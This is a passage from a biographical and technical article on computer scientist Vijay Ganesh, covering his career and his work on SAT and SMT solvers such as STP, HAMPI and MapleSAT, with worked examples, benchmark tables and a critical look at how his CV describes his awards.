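# Vijay Ganesh: a career in automated reasoning, from Stanford to Georgia Tech

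## Who is Vijay Ganesh, and what do SAT and SMT solvers do?

Vijay Ganesh is a computer scientist and professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. He works on automated reasoning, the field of building programs that draw logical conclusions, and mainly on SAT and SMT solvers. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a Boolean formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays, text or other data. Engineers use both to find bugs in software and faults in hardware. Ganesh built the solver STP at Stanford and helped build another, HAMPI, at MIT. His group at the University of Waterloo later produced MapleSAT and MathCheck.

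Ganesh gives these dates in his CV:

| Dates | Institution | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | College of Engineering, Trivandrum, Kerala | B.Tech, electronics and communication |
| November 1994 – December 1995 | Larsen & Toubro, Mumbai | Software engineer |
| February 1996 – September 1997 | Texas Instruments, Bangalore | Software engineer |
| June 2000 | Stanford University | MS, electrical engineering |
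| September 2007 | Stanford University | PhD, computer science, under David Dill |
| October 2007 – September 2012 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research scientist |
| September 2012 – September 2023 | University of Waterloo, Canada | Assistant professor; associate professor from July 2018 |
| Since September 2023 | Georgia Institute of Technology | Professor |

### Early jobs and EXPRESSION

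In both of his jobs in India, Ganesh wrote software closely tied to hardware. At Larsen & Toubro, he wrote code for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machinery. At Texas Instruments, he wrote instruction-set simulators for the company's C54x signal-processing chips. These simulators let engineers run the chips' code on an ordinary computer.

In March 1999 Ganesh and five co-authors published his first paper to win lasting notice at DATE, a European conference on electronic design. It presented EXPRESSION, a language for describing a processor together with its memory. A team designing a chip for an embedded device may want to compare many variants, and each variant needs its own compiler and simulator before the team can measure how well it runs programs. With EXPRESSION the designer writes one description of the chip's parts and the behaviour of its instructions,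 and software generates the compiler and the simulator from it. Ganesh had been writing simulators by hand at Texas Instruments. The project's web page, the University of California, Irvine's *EXPRESSION* (2003), also lists the automatic extraction of reservation tables, which show the hardware units each instruction occupies, and when, so that the compiler can order instructions without collisions.

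The work came from the University of California, Irvine, although Ganesh's CV has no Irvine entry. Irvine issued a technical report on the language in 1998 with Ganesh as one of six authors, and the ACES Laboratory's *EXPRESSION User Manual* (2003) lists him among seven people whose contributions made the system possible. The 1998 report falls in a gap in his CV, which has no dated entry between Texas Instruments in September 1997 and a summer internship at the research institute SRI International in 1999. His role at Irvine is unclear.

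In 2008 EXPRESSION received a citation as one of DATE's most influential papers of the past ten years. Ganesh describes this as "best paper in 10 years", which is too strong. EXPRESSION was one of 30 papers, three from each year, that Lauwereins and Madsen, the editors of the conference's anniversary volume, chose with the help of the ten programme chairs. Ganesh is the third of its six authors. The citation is still a real distinction, and perhaps a firmer one than for a later paper, since the editors remarked that citation indexes could already show the impact of the conference's first years.

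Most of the record of Ganesh's career comes from Ganesh himself. The university profiles, Georgia Tech's *Vijay Ganesh* and the University of Waterloo's *Vijay Ganesh*, follow his *Brief Bio and CV* closely, in places word for word, so they add little independent support. The main dates agree, but the descriptions of prizes sometimes differ. For a Google research award he won in 2013, the CV lists 15 winners worldwide in software engineering, while his home page gives six. His claim that MapleSAT "has deeply impacted the field of solver design" is his own assessment and needs support from other sources.

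### Satisfiability and clause learning

SAT solvers read formulas as lists of clauses. A clause joins variables, or negated variables, with "or", and the formula is true when every clause in it is true. Take this one:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

If y is false, (x or y) requires x to be true and (not x or y) requires x to be false, which is impossible. So y must be true, and (not y or z) then requires z to be true as well. Since x can be either true or false, two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula. A SAT solver would report "satisfiable" and print one of them. Adding the clause (not z) would rule out both, and the solver would report "unsatisfiable".

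Either answer can be useful. An engineer encodes a circuit or part of a program as a formula, along with the condition that a fault occurs. A satisfying assignment is then an input that triggers the fault, and "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists among the cases the formula covers.

Trying every assignment takes too long for all but tiny formulas, so solvers combine guessing with deduction. Ganesh (2011) described the basic loop in *From SAT To SMT*, a two-part lecture at the Dagstuhl seminar centre in Germany. The solver looks for clauses in which every literal (a variable or its negation) but one is already false, and makes the remaining literal true. This step, called unit propagation, takes up most of the running time. When propagation can set no more variables, the solver picks an unassigned variable and guesses its value. If a clause then becomes false, some guess was wrong.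 Solvers that use DPLL, the method Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland had worked out by 1962, simply flip the latest guess and continue.

Modern solvers do something better, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996: conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Its smallest example needs only two clauses:

(not a or b) and (not a or not b)

The solver guesses that a is true. Then (not a or b) forces b to be true, while (not a or not b) forces b to be false. The guess has failed, so the solver adds a new clause, "not a", to its list. This clause follows from the two old ones, so adding it loses no solutions and only stops the solver from setting a to true again.

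With two clauses this saves nothing. The gain shows in an example of nine clauses from Ganesh's lecture. The solver is at its sixth guess. The first three guesses have left x9, x10 and x11 false, and x12 and x13 true. The sixth makes x1 true, and propagation takes over:

- x1 forces x2 and, because x9 is false, also x3.
- x2 and x3 together force x4.
- x4 forces x5, because x10 is false, and x6, because x11 is false.
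- One clause forbids x5 and x6 from both being true.

A DPLL solver would now set x1 to false, which also fails because x12 and x13 cause a different contradiction. It would then change the fifth guess, then the fourth, and reach the same two contradictions every time. A CDCL solver instead traces the first contradiction to its causes and records the clause (not x1 or x9 or x10 or x11). Guesses four and five did not contribute to that contradiction, so the solver drops both and returns to the third, where the new clause forces x1 to be false. This leads to the contradiction from x12 and x13, which shows that the five early values cannot all hold. The solver reaches this result without trying any alternatives for guesses four and five.

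The solver still has to choose which variable to guess next, using a rule called a branching heuristic. The standard one in 2011 was VSIDS, which Sharad Malik's group at Princeton had published ten years before. It gives every variable a score, which goes up when the variable occurs in a newly learned clause. All scores shrink steadily by a constant factor, so recent clauses count most, and the solver guesses the variable with the highest score. Ganesh wrote "This is pure magic" on the slide and offered his audience no theory of why it works.

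### From true and false to machine numbers

The answer to a question about numbers can depend on the kind of number a program uses. For example, x + 1 is never less than x if x is a mathematical integer, but it can be if x is an unsigned 8-bit number, which a computer stores in one byte and which ranges from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, because 256 does not fit in the byte and the result wraps around. So 255 satisfies the condition, and it is the only one of the 256 possible values that does.

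A bit-vector is a value stored in a fixed number of bits. A solver that treated numbers as ideal integers would rule out x + 1 < x, and a tool built on it would miss every bug that depends on wrapping. In the second part of *From SAT To SMT*, Ganesh (2011) discussed one such bug. A short C program reserves a block of memory, with a size taken from its input, and then writes into the block in a loop. The danger is that ptr + i + j could be less than ptr, where ptr is the address of the block and i and j are offsets into it. This is the same kind of condition as x + 1 < x, but with 32 bits instead of 8. If the solver finds values that satisfy it, those values give the tester an input that triggers the overflow.

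The name SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A theory here is a set of rules for one kind of data, such as bit-vectors, integers or strings. In the common design a SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula, and a specialised theory solver checks whether the facts it has picked can hold together. Ganesh illustrated this with functions f and g, about which the solver is told nothing at all:

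g(a) = c, and (f(g(a)) ≠ f(c) or g(a) = d), and c ≠ d

The SAT solver treats these as four statements without regard to their meaning, and it can make the formula true in several ways. The theory solver adds the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. Since g(a) equals c, f(g(a)) must equal f(c), so the middle clause can hold only if g(a) = d. But then c and d both equal g(a), which contradicts c ≠ d, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which the SAT solver could not have determined alone.

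With bit-vectors, a solver can instead translate everything into a SAT problem, as STP does. Each bit becomes a Boolean variable, and each arithmetic operation becomes the clauses that describe its circuit. For x + 1 < x on 8 bits, the only solution sets all eight bits of x to true, which makes x 255. Larger programs also read and write memory, which SMT solvers model as arrays, and a naive translation of these arrays can become unmanageably large.

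### Why are the solvers so fast?

All of this depends on SAT solvers that can handle very large formulas, although theory suggests they shouldn't be able to. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every SAT formula quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A formula with 300 variables already has about 2 × 10^90 assignments. Yet *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Ganesh's group, describes solvers that handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. In his 2011 lecture, Ganesh charted a thousandfold rise in the number of constraints solvers could handle, from about 1,000 in 1998 to a million in 2010.

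He has returned to this puzzle more often than any other. His CV lists about two dozen talks between 2017 and 2022 titled "On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers", and he used the same title for a 2020 book chapter he wrote with the logician Moshe Vardi.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and industrial formulas are not the worst case. But this doesn't explain which formulas are easy. Size is no guide, because small, randomly generated formulas can defeat solvers that handle industrial ones.

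Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be in a given formal system, gives part of an answer. When a solver reports "unsatisfiable", its run amounts to a proof. The step that turned (not a or b) and (not a or not b) into "not a" uses a rule called resolution, which merges two clauses and cancels a variable on which they disagree. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) reviews the known results. With the best possible guesses, CDCL can match any resolution proof to within a polynomial factor. DPLL can match only a restricted, tree-shaped kind of proof, and for some formulas the shortest of those is exponentially longer, so clause learning makes solvers more powerful. But real solvers do not make the best possible guesses, and unless P = NP, no deterministic algorithm can always find short resolution proofs efficiently, even when they exist.

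Researchers have yet to find the property of industrial formulas that makes short proofs both available and easy to find. Li and colleagues say such a property should track how long solvers take and support a mathematical bound on that time. They found none that did both across a large share of industrial formulas. Treewidth, which measures how far a formula's network of variables is from a tree, supports bounds, but many industrial formulas with large treewidth are still easy to solve. Modularity, which measures how cleanly the variables fall into tightly linked clusters, tracks running time, but other researchers constructed highly modular formulas whose shortest proofs are exponentially long. Li and colleagues also think it unlikely that any small set of such measures will separate all the easy formulas from the hard ones.

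The question was still open in March 2026, when *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) again reported that there was no rigorous account of which real-world formulas CDCL can handle. That May, *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) proposed using its findings in a solver for bounded model checking, where engineers unroll a system step by step and search for a failure. The solver's branching heuristic would favour the variables that link one step to the next.

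## What did Ganesh build at Stanford and MIT?

Ganesh's doctoral thesis, *Decision Procedures for Bit-vectors, Arrays, and Integers* (2007), covers three kinds of data that programs and circuits handle. A decision procedure is an algorithm that always ends with a correct yes or no answer, in this case to whether a set of constraints has a solution. He worked on integers first, in papers with his supervisor David Dill and their Stanford colleague Sergey Berezin.

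In *Deciding Presburger Arithmetic by Model Checking and Comparisons with Other Methods* (2002), Ganesh, Berezin and Dill studied formulas that can add and compare integers but cannot multiply one variable by another. They translated these formulas into problems for SMV, an existing program that explores the states a system can reach. They also compared several tools on a large set of random formulas and found that no tool was best on all of them.

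A year later, Berezin, Ganesh and Dill added integers to CVC, Stanford's SMT solver at the time, in *An Online Proof-Producing Decision Procedure for Mixed-Integer Linear Arithmetic*. They started from William Pugh's Omega test, which removes variables one by one. For real numbers, an x with s < x and x < t exists whenever s < t, so x can be replaced by that condition. This doesn't always work for integers. For example, 3 < 6, but 3 < 3x < 6 has no integer solution, only fractional ones such as x = 1.5. The Omega test therefore first checks whether the gap is wide enough to guarantee a suitable integer. If it isn't, the test searches the narrower cases one at a time, which is slow but, according to Pugh, rarely necessary.

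The new part was fitting this test into a SAT solver's search. CVC's SAT solver sent constraints to the procedure as it made guesses, so the procedure had to accept them one at a time and drop them when the solver undid a guess. The procedure also had to produce a proof of every contradiction it found. CVC used the proof to identify which guesses had caused the contradiction, and therefore which clause to learn.

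Ganesh, Berezin and Dill (2005), in *A Decision Procedure for Fixed-Width Bit-Vectors*, then added support for machine numbers to CVC Lite, a new version of CVC. In their experience, translation to SAT was the most practical method, but it breaks numbers into single bits, which hides the formula's structure. So they simplified the formula first, for example by combining like terms. They did not require equal expressions to always end up in the same form, because computing such a form is itself NP-hard for a language this rich.

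STP kept this order of work but dropped CVC Lite's framework, which used a separate procedure for each kind of data and required each procedure to report every equality it found to the others. Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues (2006) wrote in *EXE* that this exchange could require a lot of computation and led to tangled code. STP had about a quarter as much code as CVC Lite.

### How STP works

In 2007 Ganesh and Dill, in *A Decision Procedure for Bit-Vectors and Arrays*, set out the design. STP takes these steps:

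1. It substitutes known values and simplifies expressions while numbers are still whole, so that x + (−x) becomes 0.
2. It solves linear equations and removes the variables it has solved for.
3. It replaces reads from arrays with new variables, leaving out most of the constraints that connect them.
4. It translates the remaining formula into clauses about single bits.
5. It runs MiniSat, an existing SAT solver, and checks any solution against the original formula. If the solution is wrong, STP adds some of the missing array constraints and runs MiniSat again.

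STP can use MiniSat without changing it. Solvers like CVC Lite check numbers and arrays inside the SAT solver's innermost loop, the part its designers have worked hardest to make fast. STP does that work before the SAT solver runs, and sometimes these early steps solve the whole problem.

Ganesh and Dill acknowledged a weakness in the design. STP does well on a long list of conditions that must all hold, since each one may fix a value that simplifies the rest. A formula that is mainly a choice between alternatives fixes few values, and can be very difficult for STP. This matters less for tools that follow one path through a program, because they mostly produce lists of conditions.

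### Solving equations that wrap around

The linear solver in step 2 has to respect the limits of machine numbers. Ganesh and Dill used an example with 3-bit numbers, where 8 wraps to 0:

- 3x + 4y + 2z = 0
- 2x + 2y + 2 = 0
- 2x + 4y + 2z = 0

Every odd number has an inverse in this arithmetic. The inverse of 3 is 3 itself, because 3 × 3 is 9, which wraps to 1. Multiplying the first equation by 3 therefore isolates x and gives x = 4y + 2z. (The paper prints 4y + 6z, an error that does not affect the result.) Substituting this into the other two equations leaves 2y + 4z + 2 = 0 and 4y + 6z = 0.

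Now every coefficient is even, and even numbers have no inverse. The solver can still find the lower bits of y and z by dividing both equations by 2 and dropping the top bit of each variable. This leaves y + 2z + 1 = 0 and 2y + 3z = 0 in 2-bit numbers, where 4 wraps to 0, so z = 2 and y = 3. The top bits of y and z remain free, so in the original 3-bit system y is 3 or 7, z is 2 or 6, and x is always 0.

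STP finds all four solutions without a SAT search. When the equations are part of a larger formula, each bit STP fixes this way leaves MiniSat one fewer variable. The number of multiplications grows at most in proportion to the number of variables times the square of the number of equations. Ganesh and Dill credited some of the method's ideas to Clark Barrett, who had used them in an earlier Stanford solver, though that version could take exponential time.

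### Arrays and abstraction refinement

The other hard part was arrays, which represent a program's memory. Two reads of an array must return the same value if their indices are equal. The solver must enforce this rule because a program may reach the same memory cell through two different expressions. The standard translation replaces each read with a new variable and, for every pair of reads, adds the constraint that if i = j, then v = w, where v and w are the values read at i and j.

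For n different indices, that makes n(n − 1)/2 constraints. A formula with 1,000 reads of one array produces 499,500, and one with 100,000 reads produces about five billion. Ganesh pointed out in his 2011 lecture that most of these constraints are unnecessary, because most pairs of indices in ordinary programs refer to different cells.

STP therefore starts with none of these constraints and adds only those it turns out to need. This is an example of abstraction refinement: solving a simplified problem first, then restoring the constraints that the answer violates. Take a formula with two conditions, where A is an array and i is unknown:

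A[0] = 0 and A[i] = 1

STP records that A[0] is 0 and replaces A[i] with a new variable v, which leaves only v = 1. MiniSat can choose any value for i. If it chooses 1, the original formula holds and STP is finished. If it chooses 0, A[0] would have to be both 0 and 1, so STP adds the missing constraint, "if i = 0, then v = A[0]", and MiniSat has to choose another value for i.

Leaving out constraints can create false solutions but cannot remove real ones, so if the simplified formula has no solution, neither does the original, and STP can stop. The loop always ends, because at worst STP adds back every constraint it left out. When a solution is false, STP picks an index involved in the error and adds all the violated constraints that contain it. Adding one constraint at a time took too many rounds, and adding all of them would have brought back the original problem.

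Writing to arrays causes a similar difficulty. After a program writes v at index i, a read at index j returns v if i = j and the old value otherwise. With thousands of writes in a row, expanding this rule copies the whole chain for every index that the program reads. STP postpones the expansion until its other steps have turned many indices into constants. It can also leave out the constraints on writes and restore them as needed, but this sometimes takes very many rounds.

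### How much did each part help?

Cadar and colleagues ran CVC Lite and several versions of STP on 8,495 formulas from their own test programs, with a limit of 60 seconds for each formula:

| Solver | Total time (seconds) | Formulas over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CVC Lite | 60,366 | 546 |
| STP without optimisations | 3,378 | 36 |
| STP with substitution for constant indices | 1,216 | 1 |
| STP with array refinement | 624 | 1 |
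| STP with simplifications | 336 | 0 |
| STP with all three | 110 | 0 |

STP was about 550 times faster than CVC Lite, and the true gap was larger because the time limit cut off CVC Lite's slowest runs. Dropping the old framework made STP 18 times faster before any optimisation. In his CV, Ganesh attributes STP's success mainly to abstraction refinement, but ordinary algebraic simplification saved more time on these formulas. Combining both with substitution worked best.

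The 2007 tests used much larger formulas, from a tool called CATCHCONV that looks for errors in type conversion. Ganesh and Dill switched the array methods and the linear solver on and off separately. The times are in seconds:

| Formula | Both on | Array methods only | Linear solver only | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testcase15 | 66 | 192 | 64 | Out of memory |
| testcase16 | 67 | 233 | 66 | Out of memory |
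| thumbnailout-spin1 | 115 | 111 | 113 | Out of memory |
| thumbnailout-noarg | 840 | Out of memory | 840 | Out of memory |

A fifth formula ran out of memory in every mode. With the linear solver on, switching off the array methods made almost no difference, so these timings do not support Ganesh and Dill's conclusion that the hardest problems needed all the optimisations.

Refinement for writes had a clearer effect on a separate set of seven formulas. It made STP faster on four, including one where STP otherwise ran out of memory, and slower on two. Neither version solved the seventh.

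STP also did better than other solvers in comparisons, though the formulas came largely from STP's own users. Yices, a solver from SRI International, took 218 seconds on a formula that STP solved in 2.6. In other runs from 2007, which Ganesh showed in his lecture, STP solved all seven formulas while Microsoft's Z3 solved three, two of them faster than STP. The largest formula STP had solved by then was 412 megabytes, with 2.12 million 32-bit variables, and took about two minutes.

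### EXE: finding inputs that crash programs

Ganesh developed STP alongside EXE, a tool that finds crashing inputs for C programs. Cristian Cadar, Ganesh, Peter Pawlowski, Dill and Dawson Engler wrote EXE. It uses symbolic execution, which means it runs a program on an unknown input and collects the conditions that the input must meet to follow each path. When the program reaches an "if" that depends on the input, EXE splits the run in two and uses STP to check whether each branch is possible. Before a division or a memory access, it uses STP to check whether any input on that path could cause an error. If so, STP's solution gives an input that triggers the error.

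Cadar and colleagues demonstrated this on a 24-line program with an array a that holds 1, 3, 5 and 2, and an unknown index i. The program stops if i is 4 or more. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from a[i], uses the result as an index into a, and divides the value it finds there by a[i]. EXE found two errors:

- If i is 2, the 5 becomes 4, and the program reads a[4], which is beyond the end of the array.
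- If i is 0, the 1 becomes 0, and the program divides by zero.

It also showed that the program's two built-in checks could never fail. The authors had tried to work this out by hand but kept making mistakes, so they used EXE to check their own example.

EXE found two buffer overflows in FreeBSD's packet filter code and four errors in Linux's. Packet filters are small programs that a user gives to the operating system to select network traffic. One of the Linux errors came from the wrapping described earlier. The code checked that offset + length did not exceed the size of the data, but a filter could set the offset so high that the sum wrapped around and passed the check. The offset then pointed far outside the data, and the machine crashed.

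EXE also found five memory errors in udhcpd, a server that assigns network addresses, and a group of illegal reads and writes in pcre, a widely used library for matching text patterns. The library's author soon fixed them. In earlier work, the Stanford group had used EXE to generate disk images that crashed Linux or overflowed its buffers when a user mounted them.

Such inputs would have been hard to find with random testing. On the FreeBSD filter code, a million random tests reached 57% of the program's blocks and followed only 131 paths. EXE reached the same share of blocks with 75 tests. Its speed depended heavily on the solver, because STP took between 67% and 95% of EXE's running time on four of five test programs.

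Other researchers had already built two tools, DART and CUTE, for this style of testing, which combines real and symbolic runs, so Ganesh's claim in his 2011 lecture that STP "enabled" it is too broad. STP contributed an accurate treatment of memory. Cadar and colleagues gave the example of a program that writes 0 to a[i], then 1 to a[j], and then tests whether a[i] is 0. CUTE missed the case where i equals j, which STP's array constraints cover.

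EXE had limits of its own. STP could not handle floating-point numbers, and when a program followed one unknown pointer to another, EXE had to pick one possible location for the first pointer. It also could not try every path through a large program.

### Later use and credit

EXE received the Test of Time Award at CCS, a leading computer security conference, in 2016. Ganesh is its second author, after Cadar, and he says that the papers in his CV list authors in order of contribution. STP is more clearly his own work, since he wrote most of its initial versions for his doctorate, according to the project's *Overview* page.

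The same page lists KLEE, a later symbolic execution tool from the groups of Cadar and Engler, as using STP "at its core". STP also became part of Mayhem through KLEE. Mayhem found more than 1,000 bugs in the Debian version of Linux. Other STP users included NASA's Ames Research Center and a microprocessor company that looked for faults in its circuit designs.

STP did well in SMT-COMP, the yearly contest for SMT solvers, though sources differ on its first result. In 2006 it entered only the division for 32-bit bit-vectors, where SMT-COMP also listed MathSAT, NuSMV and Yices. Ganesh's list of prizes, *Awards, Honors, Medals, and Distinctions*, gives STP first place, but Cadar and colleagues, including Ganesh, called it "co-winner" at the time, which is probably more exact. STP won the bit-vector division in 2010 and came second in 2011 and 2014. In 2021 it won the bit-vector contest for solvers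 that solve a series of related problems.

By then other people had taken over much of the work. In *STP*, Ganesh, Hansen and colleagues (2014) credit the original solver to Ganesh, working under Dill, and later releases to Trevor Hansen, working under Peter Schachte and Harald Søndergaard. The 2014 entry also used a different SAT solver, Mate Soos's CryptoMiniSat. Soos, Dan Liew and Ryan Govostes later became STP's main maintainers. Ganesh lists the 2010, 2011 and 2014 results among his distinctions, but they belong at least as much to his successors.

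### MIT: testing, repair and strings

At MIT Ganesh worked with Martin Rinard, mostly on software errors caused by bad input. In 2009 they and Tim Leek published a paper on taint-based directed fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on altered inputs to see whether it fails. Taint tracking follows data from the input through the program, so a tester can alter only the bytes that reach a risky operation.

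Ganesh worked with Fan Long, Michael Carbin and Stelios Sidiroglou on a 2012 paper about defending programs against such inputs. Their method, input rectification, changes an unusual input to resemble those a program normally handles, so that the program can process it safely. From 2009 to 2012 the US National Science Foundation supported Rinard and Ganesh with a $507,000 grant for finding and removing errors where software components meet. Rinard led the project, and Ganesh's share was a third.

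Ganesh also reused STP's central idea, abstraction refinement, in Mohawk, which he worked on with Karthick Jayaraman, Rinard and others. Mohawk applies the idea to access-control policies, the rules for who may use which data. In 2011 he organised a summer school on SAT and SMT solvers at MIT.

His best-known project from these years was HAMPI, a solver for constraints on text, or strings. Adam Kiezun was the first author of the 2009 paper, followed by Ganesh, Philip Guo, Pieter Hooimeijer and Michael Ernst. Web applications build database queries from text that users type, and a careless program lets an attacker change the query. Suppose a script inserts the user's input between the quotation marks in this query:

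SELECT m FROM messages WHERE id='...'

The script is supposed to accept only numbers, but its check passes any text that contains a digit. An attacker can therefore enter `1' OR '1'='1`, which changes the condition to `id='1' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every message, so the database returns them all.

HAMPI can search for such an input. The tester asks for a string that passes the script's check, forms a valid query, and contains the attack. The search is manageable because every string variable has a maximum length, such as 20 characters, a restriction Ganesh described in his lecture.

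With that limit, HAMPI can represent a string as a bit-vector. Twenty characters of 8 bits each take 160 bits, and joining two strings means placing their bits side by side. Other conditions become constraints on individual characters. If a three-character string must consist of digits, each of its bytes must lie between 48 and 57, the codes for 0 and 9. If it must contain "ab", either the first two characters or the last two are "ab". A grammar, such as the rules for valid database queries, allows only finitely many strings of a given length, so it can also become a finite formula. HAMPI passes the combined formula to STP and turns the solution back into text.

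An "unsatisfiable" result from HAMPI covers only strings up to the chosen length, so an attack one character longer could still exist. This limit is often acceptable for finding bugs, because any string HAMPI finds is a real solution. STP's *Overview* describes researchers using HAMPI to automatically construct attacks on web applications through database queries and scripts that run in a visitor's browser. The HAMPI paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at ISSTA, a software testing conference, in 2009 and the conference's Impact Paper Award ten years later.

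In 2012 Ganesh, Mia Minnes, Armando Solar-Lezama and Rinard studied word equations over strings with no length limit. A word equation states that two combinations of known and unknown strings are equal. For example, joining x and "a" gives the same text as joining "a" and x only if x is empty or consists entirely of a's. A solver can look for one such x, but statements of the form "for every x there is a y" are harder. According to Ganesh, a single switch between "for every" and "there is" makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. When the paper appeared that November, he had already moved to Waterloo, where he continued working on strings with the Z3str solvers.

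## What did Ganesh's group at Waterloo achieve?

In his 2011 lecture Ganesh had called VSIDS, the standard branching heuristic, "pure magic". At the University of Waterloo he tried to understand it and then to improve on it, working with his doctoral student Jia Hui Liang and two colleagues, Krzysztof Czarnecki and Pascal Poupart. In 2016 the four published two new heuristics, CHB and LRB, and gave the name MapleSAT to a solver that used LRB.

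### Guessing as a bandit problem

A variable can contribute to a conflict only while it has a value, but VSIDS counts the variable's recent appearances in learned clauses without considering how long it has had one. Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, instead measured how often a variable contributes to the clauses learned while it has a value. Suppose the solver sets a variable after learning its 100th clause and unsets it after the 105th. If the variable helped to produce the 101st and 104th clauses, it contributed to two of the five, so its learning rate is 2/5.

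The solver can measure a variable's learning rate only after setting that variable, so it has to predict which one will do well next. Liang and Ganesh treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler faces several machines and can find out how well each one pays only by playing it. Here each variable is a machine, setting it is a play, and its learning rate is the payout.

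The payouts also change as the solver learns more clauses, so recent payouts should count for more. If one machine has paid 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another 5, 4, 3 and 2, the plain averages, 2.5 and 3.5, favour the second machine. An average in which each new payout counts for half gives about 3.06 and 2.56, which favours the first.

MapleSAT keeps such an average, Q, for every variable. When it unsets a variable whose latest learning rate was r, it replaces Q with

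(1 − α)Q + αr

where α sets the weight of the new result. With α = 0.4, Q = 0.5 and r = 1, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the next rate is 0, the score drops to 0.42. The solver then guesses the unset variable with the highest score. It starts with α at 0.4 and lowers it by a millionth after each conflict, down to 0.06, so the scores move quickly at first and more slowly after several hundred thousand conflicts.

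A gambler who always plays the slot machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one. MapleSAT mostly avoids this problem without a special rule. It cannot pick a variable again until it has undone the earlier choice, and unit propagation keeps setting low-scoring variables, whose scores MapleSAT then updates too.

The full heuristic, learning rate branching (LRB), has two additions. One gives credit to variables that are not in a learned clause but helped to force the values of variables that are. The other multiplies the score of every unset variable by 0.95 after each conflict, which keeps the solver working in one part of the formula. This idea came from the group's 2015 study, which found that VSIDS tends to stay within one cluster of closely linked variables.

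CHB, the earlier heuristic, used the same formula for Q with a simpler reward. In *Exponential Recency Weighted Average Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, Liang, Ganesh and colleagues (2016) set r to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of conflicts since the variable last took part in one, and reduced r by a tenth if the latest step had caused no conflict. The solver can compute this reward from past events, so it has nothing to predict, and the LRB paper conceded that CHB was not really a learning algorithm.

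### How much better than VSIDS?

Liang and colleagues tested the heuristics on 1,975 formulas from four SAT Competitions between 2009 and 2014. They changed only the heuristic in MiniSat between runs and allowed 5,000 seconds per formula. They also ranked the heuristics on each formula by average learning rate, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Heuristic | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas solved | Total | Average rank for learning rate |
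|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSIDS | 626 | 553 | 1,179 | 3.07 |
| CHB | 673 | 562 | 1,235 | 2.74 |
| Bandit rule alone | 638 | 574 | 1,212 | 3.81 |
| Bandit rule with credit for near misses | 632 | 619 | 1,251 | 3.10 |
| LRB | 654 | 625 | 1,279 | 2.28 |

LRB solved 100 more formulas than VSIDS. That is a large gain in this field. The solver developers Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon had written that solving ten more usually indicates an important new feature. But most of the gain came from hard combinatorial puzzles. Summed over the four competitions, which share some formulas, LRB led by 94 on the puzzles and by only 13 on formulas from applications. On the 2014 application formulas, VSIDS solved 199 and LRB 193.

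The results also raise a doubt about the theory behind LRB, that a high learning rate makes a heuristic good. The bandit rule alone had the lowest learning rates, yet it solved 33 more formulas than VSIDS. A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Branching Heuristics* (Liang, Govind and colleagues, 2018), compared seven heuristics by a related measure, the number of learned clauses per guess, and found that the better ones tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't explain why those clauses help.

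### The SAT Competition medals

The four researchers and Chanseok Oh entered MapleCOMSPS in the 2016 SAT Competition, where it won the main track. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) reported in *SAT Competition 2016* that it solved 203 of 500 formulas, while Riss solved 202 and Lingeling 201. The organisers noted that a slightly different time limit or choice of formulas could have changed the order. MapleCOMSPS still depended on VSIDS, using LRB for the first 2,500 seconds and VSIDS for the other 2,500.

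Ganesh lists a second gold medal from 2016, in the "application track", but there was no such track that year. The organisers' results page, the SAT Competition's *SAT 2024 Competition*, lists MapleCOMSPS as the winner of a special prize within the main track for the best solver on application formulas. The University of Waterloo (2016) credited the prize to MapleCOMSPS_LRB, a sister version by the same team, and put MapleCOMSPS second.

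In 2017 MapleCOMSPS won silver in both the main track and the no-limit track. A family of solvers that included Maple_LCM_Dist won the main-track gold. A list of solvers from LIACS, the computer science institute in Leiden, credits Maple_LCM_Dist to Fan Xiao, Mao Luo, Chu-Min Li, Felip Manyà and Zhipeng Lü, none of them from Ganesh's team. COMiniSatPS Pulsar, which Oh had entered separately, won the no-limit gold.

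The best support for Ganesh's claim to have had a deep impact on solver design comes from other teams' later solvers. The 2017 and 2018 winners kept MapleCOMSPS's switching between heuristics, and in 2018 solvers with "Maple" in their names won all three overall medals in the main track. By 2021 the influence ran in both directions, as Nejati, Chowdhury and Ganesh built their own entry by modifying the 2018 winner (*MapleSSV SAT Solver for SAT Competition 2021*, 2021).

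CHB may have held up even better than LRB. In *Combining VSIDS and CHB Using Restarts in SAT*, Cherif, Habet and Terrioux (2021) called VSIDS and CHB state of the art and found that some ways of switching between them clearly beat either one alone. Their solver, Kissat_MAB, won that year's competition. When the solver developer Armin Biere ran past winners on the 2022 competition's formulas, Kissat_MAB came first with 284 solved. MapleCOMSPS solved 237, as did the 2017 and 2018 winners.

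### Why some formulas are easy

Liang and Ganesh described a solver as having a learning part that guesses and a logical part that gives it feedback. They hoped this description might eventually help to prove why solvers are so fast. Ganesh's group also looked for an explanation in the formulas themselves.

Their first candidate was community structure, the clusters of variables that modularity measures. A 2014 paper by Zack Newsham, Ganesh and others linked this structure to running time and won the best student paper award at SAT, the field's main conference. Since highly modular formulas can still be hard, the group then studied hierarchical community structure, which also includes the clusters inside each cluster.

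Another candidate, mergeability, concerns the clauses that resolution produces. Compare two pairs:

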